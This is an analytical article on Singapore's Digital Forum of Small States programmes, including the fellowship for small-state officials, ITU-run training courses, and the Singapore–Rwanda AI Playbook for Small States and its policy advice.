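# The Digital Forum of Small States Fellowship Programme and the AI Playbook for Small States

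## Small states and the forum that Singapore convenes

The Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS) Fellowship is a one-week programme in Singapore for senior government officials and United Nations diplomats from small countries. It began in 2023. Singapore and Rwanda published the AI Playbook for Small States, a guide to using and governing artificial intelligence, on 22 September 2024. Both grew out of the Forum of Small States (FOSS), an informal grouping of 108 countries at the UN that Singapore has chaired since 1992.

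### The Forum of Small States

Small countries have an interest in international rules because they cannot compel larger ones to do anything. In *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Opening Remarks*, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan (2022), called multilateralism "the only game in town" for them, since the alternative is that might is right. Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng (2024), in *Small States and the Multilateral System*, a report for the International Peace Institute, add that international organisations supply expertise and services at a scale that a small government cannot afford alone. A diplomat they interviewed cited a school meals programme that began with help from two UN agencies.

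In a speech at the forum's 20th anniversary, Shanmugam (2012), *Introductory Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs*, credited Chew Tai Soo, then Singapore's Permanent Representative (ambassador) to the UN, with founding the forum, working with colleagues from countries including Bahrain, Barbados, Cape Verde, Djibouti, Papua New Guinea and Uruguay. Official accounts count the founders differently. Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Small States*, the ministry's standing page, names Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde as co-founders, while Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Visit by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan to New York* (2022) lists Singapore and fifteen others as starting the group. Both accounts can be true if three ambassadors took the initiative and sixteen countries made up the first membership. The forum had 105 members by October 2012. It now has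 108, a little over half of the UN's 193 member states.

Shanmugam described two founding principles, inclusivity and informality. A country could join if it had 10 million people or fewer, whatever its land area, and could stay if its population later exceeded the limit. FOSS has no formal structure and charges no dues, and members promise only to attend meetings as diligently as they can and to take part. They remain in their regional and other groups. The forum takes no common negotiating positions, and the ministry calls it non-ideological.

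FOSS is therefore a group of UN member states but not a UN body. It meets several times a year where its members' ambassadors to the UN already work, but the countries set it up themselves and it cannot make decisions on the UN's behalf. Besides the original group in New York, it has chapters in Geneva, Vienna and London. The Geneva chapter existed by September 2019, when Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, welcomed its formation in *Welcome remarks by PM Lee Hsien Loong* (2019).

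For its first twenty years at least, this loose arrangement mostly gave members votes and information. Small states founded the forum to support one another's candidates in UN elections, according to Shanmugam. Outsiders soon found so large an audience useful too, and Ban Ki-moon addressed it when running for Secretary-General in 2006 and when seeking reappointment in 2011. The forum also brought in academics, UN officials and senior diplomats to brief members on current issues, which matters to missions with too few staff to follow every committee. Training officials in digital policy extends the forum's work of informing its members.

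FOSS's lack of common positions limits its use as a negotiating bloc. In 2023, when talks on the UN's Pact for the Future had become polarised, 55 FOSS members that wanted to bargain together left FOSS as it was and formed a separate Small States Group to put forward middle-ground proposals. The group had 64 members by September 2024, when Maliki Osman (2024), in *Remarks for Second Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Maliki Osman*, credited it with helping to drive the negotiations forward.

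The UN has no official definition of a small state. Lupel and Mälksoo (2019) observe in *A Necessary Voice* that diplomats do not apply the 10 million line rigidly, so a somewhat larger country can still see itself, and be seen, as small in matters of peace and security. The forum also has a rule against expelling members whose populations grow, so Zambia, with roughly 20 million people, is still a member. Population is a poor guide to wealth, and the members include Switzerland and Norway as well as Burundi and Haiti. A single guide for all of them therefore cannot assume a given level of income, connectivity or government staffing.

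### Why the forum added a digital arm

Lew Chuen Hong, chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched Digital FOSS on 24 October 2022 at a 30th anniversary reception in Geneva. IMDA, which regulates and promotes the country's digital economy, runs Digital FOSS.

Lew (2022), in *Transcript of Remarks by CE/IMDA Mr Lew Chuen Hong*, argued that digital technology puts small states at a particular disadvantage. Without a large home market, their firms struggle to scale up an invention. Research and development needs a critical mass of investment. Machine learning needs large datasets, which are harder to assemble from a small population. Other countries are settling the rules of the digital world in international forums where small states find it hard to be heard and the debates can be highly technical. Lew feared that the digital divide would widen, both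 between countries and within them.

The remedy had three parts, which Lew named with three verbs.

*Enabling* meant building governments' own capabilities through workshops and study visits. Lew said these would address how to keep broadband and 5G networks open and accessible, organise digital public services in areas such as health and education, raise skills (including in small businesses), and secure access to cross-border data flows without giving up privacy or security. An Open Innovation Platform would also match public bodies' problems with firms that might solve them.

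To *include* meant getting small states into international negotiations on digital rules. Lew mentioned partnerships with the ITU (the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for information and communication technologies), the UN Development Programme and the office of the UN's technology envoy.

The most ambitious and vaguest aim was to *architect*. Small states would together help design common rules and norms for a digital world that Lew described as a commons, meaning a resource that everyone can benefit from.

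Lew also suggested that size matters less in the digital world than in the physical one, provided that small countries pool information. This is optimistic and hard to reconcile with the rest of the speech, since size still matters for markets and datasets. A forum's workshops can teach an official to follow a technical debate, and governments that consult each other beforehand will probably be heard more clearly in it, but neither gives a country of half a million people a bigger home market. Agreements on cross-border data might ease the shortage of data, but those depend on other governments.

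Artificial intelligence was a minor part of the plan. Lew mentioned it once, as something that needs large datasets, in a speech five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By May 2024 it had become much more central. IMDA's *Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS)* summarises a closed-door dialogue that month between ambassadors and senior officials, chaired by Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo. The participants discussed AI governance and noted work within Digital FOSS on an AI playbook for small states.

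### The negotiations in view

In 2022, Lew had two UN processes in mind: the Global Digital Compact and the Summit of the Future. The Compact is an agreement among member states on how they will cooperate over digital technology, including AI. World leaders adopted it at the summit, held in New York in September 2024. It is an annex to the summit's main outcome, the Pact for the Future, which also covers peace and security, development and the reform of global institutions.

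Small states had considerable formal responsibility for these texts. Lupel and colleagues note that Sweden and Zambia, both FOSS members, jointly led the talks on the Compact, and that Namibia and Jamaica held similar roles for the Pact and for a declaration on future generations. They argue that chairing a negotiation is a recognised way for a small country to gain influence, because others find it less threatening and expect it to consult widely.

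At the May 2024 dialogue, Digital FOSS participants agreed that the Compact should address the circumstances small states have in common. The dialogue took place four months before the summit, while states were still negotiating, so its summary is evidence of what members wanted but not of whether they got it. The day after the summit closed, Maliki Osman presented the Playbook as a product of the same collective effort, a framework that would help small and developing countries use AI for the public good.

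CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026) reported that Balakrishnan continued the argument for small states' voice in October 2026, calling for a compact between governments, technology firms and the wider international community on common norms and guardrails. The inclusion of technology firms is notable because, although Lew's 2022 speech included industry in the dialogues that FOSS would arrange, the negotiations it singled out were between states.

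### Who runs and pays for what

Three Singaporean agencies train foreign officials in digital subjects. IMDA runs the Digital FOSS programmes. The foreign ministry runs the Singapore Cooperation Programme, a much larger and older set of courses that had trained more than 100,000 officials from around the world by 2022. The Cyber Security Agency offers technical training through a centre that Singapore set up for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

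The foreign ministry also offers "FOSS for Good", an assistance package specifically for FOSS members that is part of the Cooperation Programme. It ran in the 2022 and 2023 financial years and covered subjects including digital transformation and recovery from COVID-19. Singapore renewed it for 2025 and 2026.

In June 2023 the three agencies jointly pledged S$10 million over four years to Partner2Connect, a coalition through which the ITU collects promises from governments and companies to extend internet access and digital skills. According to the announcement, which Coordinates' *Singapore pledges S$10 million to the ITU P2C Digital Coalition* (2023) reproduces closely, the agencies would commit this sum "in funding and resources" to the digital training of 2,400 officials, or about S$4,200 each. They would run the courses themselves, and part of the sum may be staff time or facilities.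 Digital Watch's *Singapore contributes $10M to ITU's coalition on global digital capabilities* describes the pledge more broadly as a financial contribution to the coalition, which could suggest that Singapore gave money to the ITU.

ITU's *Flash Edition 09* values the pledge at US$7.5 million and reports 43 programmes for 939 officials from more than 94 countries between January 2023 and October 2025. That is 39% of the 2,400 target after 34 of the 48 months. To reach the target by the end of 2026, the agencies would have to train about 100 officials a month, up from fewer than 30. The ITU's count seems to cover only in-person sessions, so any online training could narrow the gap.

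The same bulletin reports on the outcome of Lew's idea of matching problems with solvers. IMDA and the UN Development Programme opened a challenge in Trinidad and Tobago in March 2024, asking for ways to use data on transport infrastructure, and the winner finished a proof of concept in September 2025. The ITU says the project has benefited an estimated 15,000 people, but since the prototype had only just been finished, that is more likely the number of people it could serve.

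The pledge plausibly pays for the Digital FOSS Fellowship, but this is undocumented. OpenGov Asia's *Singapore Empowering Global Digital Transformation for Sustainable Development* presents Digital FOSS as IMDA's share of the effort, then describes the first Fellowship, which had just brought in fellows from ten countries. It does not say that pledge money covered the cost. The funding is clearer for a related five-day course, which the ITU and IMDA organised together for up to 30 senior officials from FOSS countries. ITU's *Empowering small states* says that participation, including flights, lodging and meals, was free thanks to support from Singapore's government.

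### The older fellowship for ambassadors

Singapore's foreign ministry has run a separate FOSS Fellowship since 2015. It invites ambassadors based in the cities where FOSS has chapters to spend about a week in Singapore, meeting ministers and visiting public agencies. By 2025 it had hosted 147 ambassadors from 85 countries.

The ministry publishes a short notice before each visit. The details below come from its notices for the 12th visit (February 2024), 13th (August 2024), 14th (July 2025), 15th (March 2026), 16th (April 2026) and 17th (July 2026).

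| Visit | Dates | Ambassadors | UN post | Digital subjects on the programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12th | 19–23 February 2024 | 12 | New York | Cyber security, digital transformation |
| 13th | 5–9 August 2024 | 7 | New York | Digital transformation |
| 14th | 21–25 July 2025 | 15 | New York | None listed |
| 15th | 2–6 March 2026 | 13 | New York | Digital transformation |
| 16th | 11–15 April 2026 | 13 | Geneva | Digital transformation |
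| 17th | 26–31 July 2026 | 12 | New York | Digital technology, artificial intelligence |

Digital policy is one of many subjects on these visits. Every programme includes urban planning and sustainable development, while the July 2025 programme listed water management and anti-corruption enforcement but nothing digital. AI appears by name only in the July 2026 programme. There were three visits in the first seven months of 2026, compared with one in all of 2025. Gabon, Namibia and Papua New Guinea were each represented on two of the 2026 visits, by an ambassador from New York in March and one from Geneva in April.

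The guest lists also include countries too large to meet the forum's own definition of small. Ghana, Sri Lanka and Tanzania were on the July 2026 visit, and all three had passed 10 million people well before 1992. Either FOSS has admitted countries that never met its criterion or the ministry invites some non-members. The notices do not show which, so a place on a visit is weak evidence of membership.

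The Digital FOSS Fellowship resembles this scheme in name and length, and its first fellows met some of the same ministers, including Balakrishnan and Teo. But IMDA runs it, and it covers only digital policy. It takes senior officials from national capitals as well as diplomats at the UN. The diplomats can argue a position on AI in negotiations in New York, but the officials at home are more likely to have to draft the policy or buy the system.

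## The fellowship: who attends and what is taught

IMDA also runs the Digital FOSS Executive Programme for mid-level officials in the capitals of FOSS countries. It too lasts one week and began in 2023, according to IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), and by September 2024 more than 25 countries had taken part in at least one of the two programmes.

### What IMDA has published about the two programmes

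IMDA names only one subject for these weeks, the flow of data across borders, as an example of how small states can advance data protection at home and abroad. Participants also meet their counterparts and compare what their governments do. Artificial intelligence appears in a broader list of issues Digital FOSS works on, along with data, digital utilities and quantum standards. Fellows in 2023 or 2024 may well have spent hours on AI, but IMDA does not say whether they did.

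Teo, the digital minister, told a New York audience in September 2024 that both programmes run every year. She explained that Singapore also learns from the problems other governments face, according to her ministry's transcript, MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo's comments on the Unlocking Potential* (2024). IMDA's annual report for 2024/25, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*, confirms that the programmes are annual and take place in Singapore. It adds that partnerships with the ITU, the UN Development Programme, Google and Meta allow those organisations to hold a dialogue with Digital FOSS representatives. The report does not explain what Google and Meta do, so they could be presenting their products to fellows or discussing how governments should regulate them.

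The number of people who have attended is unknown. The figure of "more than 25" counts countries across both programmes. The first Fellowship brought in people from ten countries, so more than fifteen others must have joined through a later Fellowship or the Executive Programme. After less than two years, the participating countries made up roughly a quarter of the forum's 108 members.

All of Singapore's pledged training averages about 22 officials per programme, based on the ITU's totals. If the two Digital FOSS programmes are typical and each runs once a year, together they train about 44 people a year, a small part of Singapore's effort. This estimate could easily be wrong, because the average covers everything from cyber security workshops to courses for senior regulators.

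Neither IMDA's web page on Digital FOSS nor its annual report names a cohort or gives a later count of countries. No fellow or fellow's ministry appears to have published an account of the week. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does list the ambassadors' countries in its notices for the older FOSS Fellowship. A similar list from IMDA would at least show whether the same governments keep sending fellows and whether the poorest members get places.

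The names of the schemes are easy to confuse. The "FOSS for Good" package also included an Executive Programme, but it was for senior officials. South-South Galaxy's *Forum of Small States (FOSS) for Good Technical Assistance Package*, an entry on a UN platform for cooperation among developing countries, describes it as a yearly course on leadership and governance. Attendance figures for that course therefore do not cover IMDA's programme for mid-level staff.

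### Two courses for directors

IMDA has not published a syllabus for the Fellowship or the Executive Programme. The best public evidence of what it teaches small states comes from two courses it ran with the ITU for officials from FOSS countries. The first was "Governance, Innovation and Inclusion". Its successor, "Empowering Small States", was due to start on 4 November 2024. The ITU advertised both through its training platform, the ITU Academy.

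| | Governance, Innovation and Inclusion | Empowering Small States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organiser listed | IMDA | ITU and IMDA |
| Level | Introductory | Intermediate |
| Rank sought | About director | About director or above |
| Places | No limit listed | 25, later 30 |
| Length | Five full days | Five full days, 30 hours |
| National examples | Singapore | Singapore and other small states |
| Speakers | Senior policymakers, academics or people from industry | Senior Singaporean policymakers and one ITU speaker |
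| Place of AI | One of 17 listed topics | Part of one of five learning outcomes |

No public document shows whether these courses are a separate line of training or a part of the Fellowship that IMDA adapted for regulators. They have the same organiser, length and pool of countries as the Fellowship, and IMDA names the ITU as a partner in the Digital FOSS programmes. A director in a national regulator would also count as a senior official. But the ITU sought people from the authorities that oversee digital services and communications, which excludes the UN diplomats who are part of the Fellowship's intended audience. The Executive Programme is a poorer match because it is for mid-level staff, and the ITU uses neither programme's name in describing the courses. The organiser probably uses much the same material and speakers for all of them, though a programme attended by ambassadors is likely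 to give more time to negotiations.

Applicants for the second course needed approval from both IMDA and the ITU. An early ITU notice set a limit of 25 people and a registration deadline of 4 October, a month before the course began. The ITU later listed a limit of 30, but even then fewer than a third of FOSS members could have sent one person each. The ITU encouraged applications from women and from people from developing countries, including the least developed, landlocked and small island states. It has not published the selection criteria or the home countries of those accepted.

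Singapore covered the expenses, so ministries with no travel budget could compete for places with those that had a large one. But a small regulator, which may have only a few directors, still had to do without one for a week. The ITU also offered both courses only in English, while many FOSS governments work in French, Portuguese, Spanish or Arabic. Officials who can follow 30 hours of regulatory teaching in English are not always those who need it most.

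### The week's teaching

Both courses began with a panel discussion, continued with three modules (governance, innovation and inclusion) and ended with another panel discussion. Each module had four to six 90-minute lectures and ended with a multiple-choice quiz. Participants also met for three group reflections to set goals, check their progress and wrap up. They received reading before each day's classes and visited innovation centres or laboratories, twice on the first course.

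Judging by the planned hours, lectures probably took up most of the course. Four lectures per module would take 18 hours, and the panels and group reflections another seven and a half. On the 30-hour second course, that would leave four and a half hours for the quizzes and site visits. Five lectures per module would leave no time for either. Unless the visits fell outside the 30 hours, the organisers could fit in little more than the minimum of four per module, which would have filled about 60% of the week.

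For the first course the ITU published a detailed syllabus. The governance module was by far the fullest, with ten topics in three groups:

- how to regulate and build networks, which took in competition in the communications market, the planning and financing of infrastructure, emergency preparedness and the environmental effects of technology;
- how to protect consumers, through policy on online harms, AI governance, personal data and cyber security;
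- international agreements on digital trade and the digital economy.

The innovation module covered support for new technology firms, help for small businesses that want to use digital tools, and what the syllabus calls digital public goods and utilities. These are systems that many organisations can share, such as a national digital identity or software for trade documents. Teo's New York remarks give an idea of how Singapore presents this subject. According to MDDI's transcript, she argued that governments have to bring some order to such systems, because citizens would otherwise have to enrol separately with each organisation that ran its own identity scheme. She also argued that a government that has never delivered digital services lacks the knowledge to regulate them well. That is a good reason to take regulators to see working systems as well as lecturing them.

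In the inclusion module, participants studied digital skills, the price of devices, access for people with disabilities, and partnerships between government, business and community groups. In a closing session, they were asked to imagine a common digital future, wording that recalls Lew's aim to "architect" shared rules.

The second course kept the three modules and the closing session. The ITU had described the first course as an account of Singapore's own approaches, but it promised relevant examples from other small states in the second. This was a sensible change, since Singapore is a rich city-state with one level of government, and a regulator from a poor country of scattered islands can copy only some of what it does. However, the planned speakers were still all from Singapore's government, except for one from the ITU, so participants would have had to supply much of the experience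 from other countries themselves.

To earn the ITU's certificate on the second course, participants had to attend, participate actively, submit an evaluation form and score more than 70% across the quizzes. The ITU planned five questions for each learning outcome, in random order, at least a quarter of which would require more than one correct answer. The quizzes are a fair check on whether participants absorbed the lectures, but cannot show whether a director wrote better regulations after returning home. The ITU has not published pass rates or the results of the evaluation forms.

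### How much of the teaching concerned AI

Little of the first course dealt with AI. AI governance was one of ten topics in the governance module and one of 17 across all three modules. The governance module had four to six lectures for its ten topics, or an average of 36 to 54 minutes per topic. The organisers may have spent longer on AI, but that would have left less time for subjects such as cyber security or data protection, which small states also need.

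AI was more prominent in the second course. The first course's four learning outcomes did not mention it. The ITU listed five outcomes for the second, and the one without a clear predecessor was that participants should be able to "describe the potential and risks of AI and Emerging Technologies" for small states. This is a modest goal. An official who meets it is better prepared to read a draft law or question a supplier, but would need more training to write the law or test the product.

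Despite that new emphasis, AI and emerging technologies accounted for only a fifth of the quiz questions, because every outcome had the same number. If all questions carried equal marks, a participant could have got all of those wrong and still passed with 80% by answering the rest correctly. An ITU certificate is therefore evidence of a general grounding in digital policy, but not necessarily of much knowledge about AI.

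This balance is defensible because a regulator can do little about AI in a country without reliable networks, a data protection law or staff who understand cyber security, and the forum's members include many governments still working on all three. However, the programme lacks depth. A director can learn which questions to ask in five days divided among so many subjects, but an official who has to draft an AI policy needs longer and more specialised help. Singapore's other courses may provide some of it. The ITU names AI, data governance and national cyber security strategy as subjects of the wider training that Singapore pledged, but does not say how many hours or officials are planned for each.

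### The fellows and the UN's advisory body

In May 2024 the Digital FOSS Fellows discussed AI governance with members of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. António Guterres had set up the body in 2023 to recommend how countries should govern the technology together. It held its final meeting in Singapore on 28 and 29 May, and Singapore arranged a session between its members and Digital FOSS. According to an IMDA press release carried by ANTARA News, they talked particularly about what AI governance means for small states and the difficulties those states face.

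The day after the meeting ended, Digital FOSS ambassadors and senior officials held their dialogue with Teo at the Asia Tech x Singapore summit. IMDA does not say whether any fellows were there, but the Fellowship recruits from those two groups. IMDA may have scheduled that year's Fellowship to coincide with the summit, which brings many ministers, officials and technology executives to the city every year. That would give a small class access, at little extra expense, to people whom most of its members would struggle to meet from home.

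In the session with the advisory body, officials could tell international advisers what a proposal would demand of a government with few technical staff, and hear at once whether the argument persuaded anyone. On the ITU courses, they mostly heard from policymakers in Singapore and answered questions with set answers. The session was close to the diplomats' ordinary work, since states were then negotiating the Global Digital Compact in New York. Officials from capitals seldom get such practice. They could also contribute knowledge that an ambassador may lack, such as which rules their ministry has the staff to enforce.

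It is much harder to say whether the fellows influenced the advice. They spoke at the body's last meeting, when its members had presumably settled many of their views, although its final report did not appear until September. IMDA's release gives the subject of the exchange but not the number of fellows, their countries or any arguments they made. Without a record of the discussion, outsiders cannot trace any of the report's recommendations to it. The evidence does show that small-state officials were able to speak to the body before it published its final advice, and that they had this opportunity because they were Digital FOSS Fellows.

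## The AI Playbook: how it was made and what it advises

Singapore and Rwanda announced the Playbook on 30 May 2024, at Teo's Digital FOSS dialogue. The New Times (2024), a Rwandan newspaper, reported that 18 member states attended and that the two governments expected to publish the Playbook by the end of the year. Consultation had been under way since the start of 2024, according to Human Resources Online's *Singapore and Rwanda launch first AI playbook for small states* (2024). Teo launched the finished guide on 22 September, at the Summit of the Future in New York. IMDA had developed it with Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, though how they divided the writing is unknown.

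### What members asked for

Singapore asked every Digital FOSS member what made AI difficult for it and what help it wanted. The main problems members reported were too little funding, home markets too small for economies of scale, poor access to data, and a shortage of people with AI skills. Lew had named market size and data as handicaps in 2022, so the consultation mostly confirmed what Singapore already thought on those points. Members wanted help spreading the use of AI, especially among the small firms that make up most of their economies. They also wanted help governing it and protecting people it might harm or leave behind.

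It is less clear how many governments replied. In the Playbook, IMDA thanks 24 countries, the ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The 24 range from Switzerland and Denmark to Lesotho, Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste. Counting the two countries that wrote the Playbook, that makes 26, or about a quarter of the forum's 108 members, though others may have replied without being mentioned. allAfrica reported input from all 108, but that is probably the number Singapore contacted.

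Ten of the 24 also supplied statements for the opening pages. Most are endorsements, but some contain requests. Hamza Ammar Maatoq, an official at Libya's communications authority, said that some small countries are advancing quickly while others are "still feeling their way", and asked for exchange visits between them. Costa Rica's science ministry asked for material in several languages and case studies specific to each region.

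The playbook's purpose broadened between May and September. MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Digital Forum* (2024) calls it an "AI Governance Playbook" that would address the secure design, development, evaluation and implementation of AI systems. By September, the title no longer included "Governance", and only one of the four chapters was mainly about making AI safe and trustworthy. Neither government seems to have explained the change. The most likely reason is the consultation, since members short of money, data and staff would have had little use for a manual on secure model design when few of them build models. However, officials who want to learn how to evaluate an AI system will find only one short passage on it.

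The Playbook consists mostly of "focal points", each addressing a question that members raised and offering some considerations, often with a national example in a box.

| Chapter | Focal points | Countries with a national example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laying key building blocks | 5 | Denmark, Estonia, Rwanda, Singapore, Switzerland |
| Driving AI development and use | 4 | Finland, Mauritius, Rwanda |
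| Fostering a trusted environment | 4 | Malta, New Zealand (two), Singapore (two) |
| Forging global partnerships and cooperation | None | Slovakia |

### Skills, computing power and data

On skills, the two governments recommend designing university courses around what employers need, retraining technical staff, and giving some AI training to the rest of the workforce. The fullest example is Estonia, whose AI strategy for 2024 to 2026 includes a master's programme in data science and AI, more doctoral scholarships, and training for a tenth of public employees each year. By 2030, Estonia wants 80% of its population to have basic AI and data skills, and the whole public sector and 75% of the private sector to use AI.

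Russo, Mollins and Rispal, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, report that 23.4% of Estonian enterprises used AI in 2025, up from around 14% a year earlier. To reach 75% by 2030, Estonia would have to add about ten percentage points every year, slightly more than it added in 2025. Firms use AI mainly for marketing and administration, and less for production or research. Russo and colleagues also give the budget, which the Playbook omits. Estonia committed at least €85 million for 2024 to 2026, or about €60 per resident.

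Singapore and Rwanda also describe their own programmes. Singapore had retrained 243,000 people through a scheme for technology skills. Rwanda has hosted a branch of Carnegie Mellon University since 2011 and has promised basic digital literacy to more than five million citizens. Rwanda's digital literacy pledge is a more realistic model for many FOSS members than a new master's degree in AI.

The AI Playbook advises governments to choose their source of computing power according to how sensitive the work is. A government might build its own data centre for national security and rent capacity from a cloud company for everything else. Switzerland's example suggests that governments could also share computing power. Its foreign ministry, two Swiss technical universities and several partners launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) in January 2024 to give research projects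 access to supercomputers, data and expertise. Katharina Frey, a Swiss diplomat, told Swissinfo that a handful of companies can develop large models while most of the world lacks the necessary computing power.

According to the Playbook, ICAIN was on track to be fully operational by early 2025. *The International Computation and AI Network*, a page from CSC, the Finnish computing centre that helped found ICAIN, lists pilots on weather prediction for African farmers, plant disease and humanitarian work, but still gives early 2025 as the planned date. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also presents the shared network as an aim. More recently, the Swiss AI Initiative, a national research programme, has described ICAIN as its connection to the UN and to researchers in underserved regions. The network exists, but it is hard to tell how much computing time small states have received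 from it.

Sharing is also easier for some members than for others. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that Switzerland and Finland host two of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Estonia has none, but Russo and colleagues explain that it can use the Finnish machine through European partnerships. A Caribbean or Pacific island has no such arrangement and must win a place in a programme that others run.

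The two governments suggest giving companies selective access to datasets the state already holds. Denmark opened a catalogue of public datasets in 2022 and has been collecting Danish-language material, free for anyone to use, so that developers can build tools that work in Danish. This is a useful precedent for other countries whose languages have too few speakers to interest large AI companies. Bhutan, for instance, is developing its own language model. The chapter ends with advice to choose energy-efficient suppliers, in a paragraph on electricity and water use.

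### Use in industry and government

Since small states lack the resources to try AI everywhere, the two governments advise starting with industries that already matter to the economy. In Mauritius, the Cane Industry Authority uses drones to monitor fields and apply products to them. AI analysis of images and sensor readings identifies plants under stress, and a mobile app helps growers decide when to sow and irrigate. The Playbook credits AI in Mauritian farming with higher yields and lower water use, but gives no figures and cites no study.

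The health example from Rwanda was out of date before the Playbook appeared. Rwanda has roughly one doctor for every 10,000 patients. The Playbook describes, in the present tense, chatbots that guide call-centre nurses through questions for each caller to help the nurses identify urgent cases. It does not name the supplier, which was almost certainly Babyl, the Rwandan service of the British company Babylon. Babylon announced that Babyl's call-centre nurses were using its AI triage tool to help question patients. The Playbook also mentions Chatbots RESET, a set of principles for using chatbots responsibly in healthcare, and HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022) confirms that the Rwandan pilot of those principles evaluated Babylon's tool.

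Babyl stopped operating in September 2023, a year before the Playbook came out. By then it had reached 450 of Rwanda's 510 primary health facilities, according to Furere, Absolomon and colleagues in *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*. They describe the halt as a pause for redesign and conclude that problems such as low digital literacy, slow service and poor integration with clinics contributed to it. However, they conducted their interviews between October 2022 and January 2023, before the service stopped, so the interviews are good evidence of what patients and staff found difficult but much weaker evidence of why Babyl closed.

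The parent company's finances are a better explanation. The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (August 2023) reported that Babylon had lost $221.4 million in 2022 and that Rwanda's health ministry was in talks to keep the service going. Vota's *Babyl Paradox* (2025) blames Rwanda's dependence on a foreign owner. It cites research in which Babyl's remote staff questioned people posing as patients with malaria or respiratory infections more thoroughly than clinics did, and ordered fewer unnecessary tests. The research does not isolate the effect of the AI tool. Together with Babylon's losses, it suggests that a government can choose a good service and still lose it if the owner runs into financial trouble.

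The RESET pilot tested principles of safety, accountability and transparency, and the World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework* explains that the pilot's findings took the form of questions and answers with the service provider. The pilot was not designed to catch the risk that the company would go out of business, so a ministry that followed the Playbook's example would have checked how the chatbot behaved without checking for that risk.

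The AI Playbook recommends setting up "sandboxes", controlled settings where small firms can try out AI products with help from the government and larger technology companies before using them fully. It gives no national example for this advice, although small firms were one of the members' main concerns.

Governments can also encourage industry by using AI themselves. The Playbook recommends small pilots in services such as health and transport, along with training suited to each official's job. In the first half of 2024, Finland's transport and communications ministry tested whether generative AI could speed up the drafting of laws, using the EU's Data Act as test material. The ministry evaluated only Finnish language models, to avoid depending on foreign ones. Most FOSS members could not do the same, because they have no domestic models. The Playbook does not report how well the Finnish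 models drafted.

### Building trust

The chapter on trust distinguishes faults in a model, such as bias or "hallucination" (confidently inventing facts), from harm that people do with it, such as spreading misinformation or attacking computer systems. It mainly recommends adopting a framework that covers both.

Singapore's Model Governance Framework for Generative AI has nine parts. Four cover stages in a system's life: training data, development and deployment, incident reporting, and testing by outsiders. The other five are accountability, security, content provenance (ways to tell where a text or image came from), research on safety and alignment (aiming to make models act as their developers intend), and use of AI for the public good. The framework is a good checklist, but a small ministry cannot do most of what is on it because the companies that build the models control the training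 data and the development process.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that Singapore decides what its rules cover solely by the type of content a model produces, while the European Union and South Korea look at properties of the model and add a numerical threshold. Singapore's approach is simpler for a small regulator to apply, but it does not single out the most powerful models for closer attention.

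Singapore also offers two free testing tools. AI Verify is for traditional AI, such as systems that classify or predict, and combines technical tests with checks on whether an organisation follows principles such as transparency. Project Moonshot is for generative AI. It runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and supports red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Both are open source, so outside developers can add to them.

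These tools are probably the most immediately usable part of the Playbook, but someone still has to choose suitable tests and interpret the results. GovInsider's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* puts the technical staff of data protection authorities in small island states at one to five people. The regulator also needs access to the system, which a foreign supplier may not want to give.

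The two governments suggest that countries start regulating AI with the laws they already have. A data protection law applies to personal data whether or not AI is involved, and a misinformation law can cover false stories generated with AI. Governments would then look for gaps, amend the laws where necessary and issue guidelines for problems specific to AI. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner took a similar approach in 2023, explaining how the Privacy Act's 13 principles apply at each stage, from collecting training data to acting on a model's answer. The same year, several senior New Zealand officials issued interim advice to government agencies on generative AI.

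Later research gives this approach some support. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* finds that a quarter of the rules in its sample apply to a single sector, and that these rules are the only AI governance in places without a general AI law. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) cites work arguing that the most productive course is to strengthen institutions that already govern related fields. But to follow the advice, a FOSS member without a working data protection law would first have to pass one, and the Playbook has no example of a country doing that.

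The chapter's final focal point is the public. People who understand AI are harder to deceive with it, so the Playbook recommends lessons for students, community classes for the elderly and campaigns about scams. Malta has put AI ethics into its national curriculum and is piloting an application that adapts to pupils' ability in mathematics.

### Partnerships

Slovakia is the only national example in the last chapter. It presided over the adoption of the OECD's AI Principles in 2019, the first intergovernmental agreement on AI, and led the working group that updated them in 2024. The Playbook traces the influence of these principles on the G20's principles, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the EU's AI Act. This fits the argument by Lupel and colleagues that small countries gain influence by chairing. But most FOSS members do not belong to the OECD, so the negotiations on the Global Digital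 Compact, which Zambia co-led, would have been a closer parallel for them.

The remaining boxes describe the Digital FOSS training programmes, the ITU and UNDP. The ITU's AI for Good platform holds more than 150 webinars a year and an annual summit in Geneva. According to IEEE's *Geneva Digital Week* (2026), the July 2026 summit took place in the same week as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A government that can afford only one trip should get more out of it as a result. UNDP assesses how ready countries are to use AI. An assessment of its own circumstances may be more useful to a poor member than another country's success story. UNDP had completed 26 assessments by July 2026, with ten more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026).

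### The Playbook as guidance

The Playbook's examples are skewed towards high-income countries, which supply 11 of its 14 national boxes. Six of these describe European countries, three Singapore and two New Zealand. The only other members represented are Rwanda, with two boxes, and Mauritius, with one. No box covers Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands, although Costa Rica asked for regional case studies. Sixteen of the 24 countries that IMDA thanks also have no box. The chapter on trust, where institutions matter most, uses examples only from Singapore, New Zealand and Malta.

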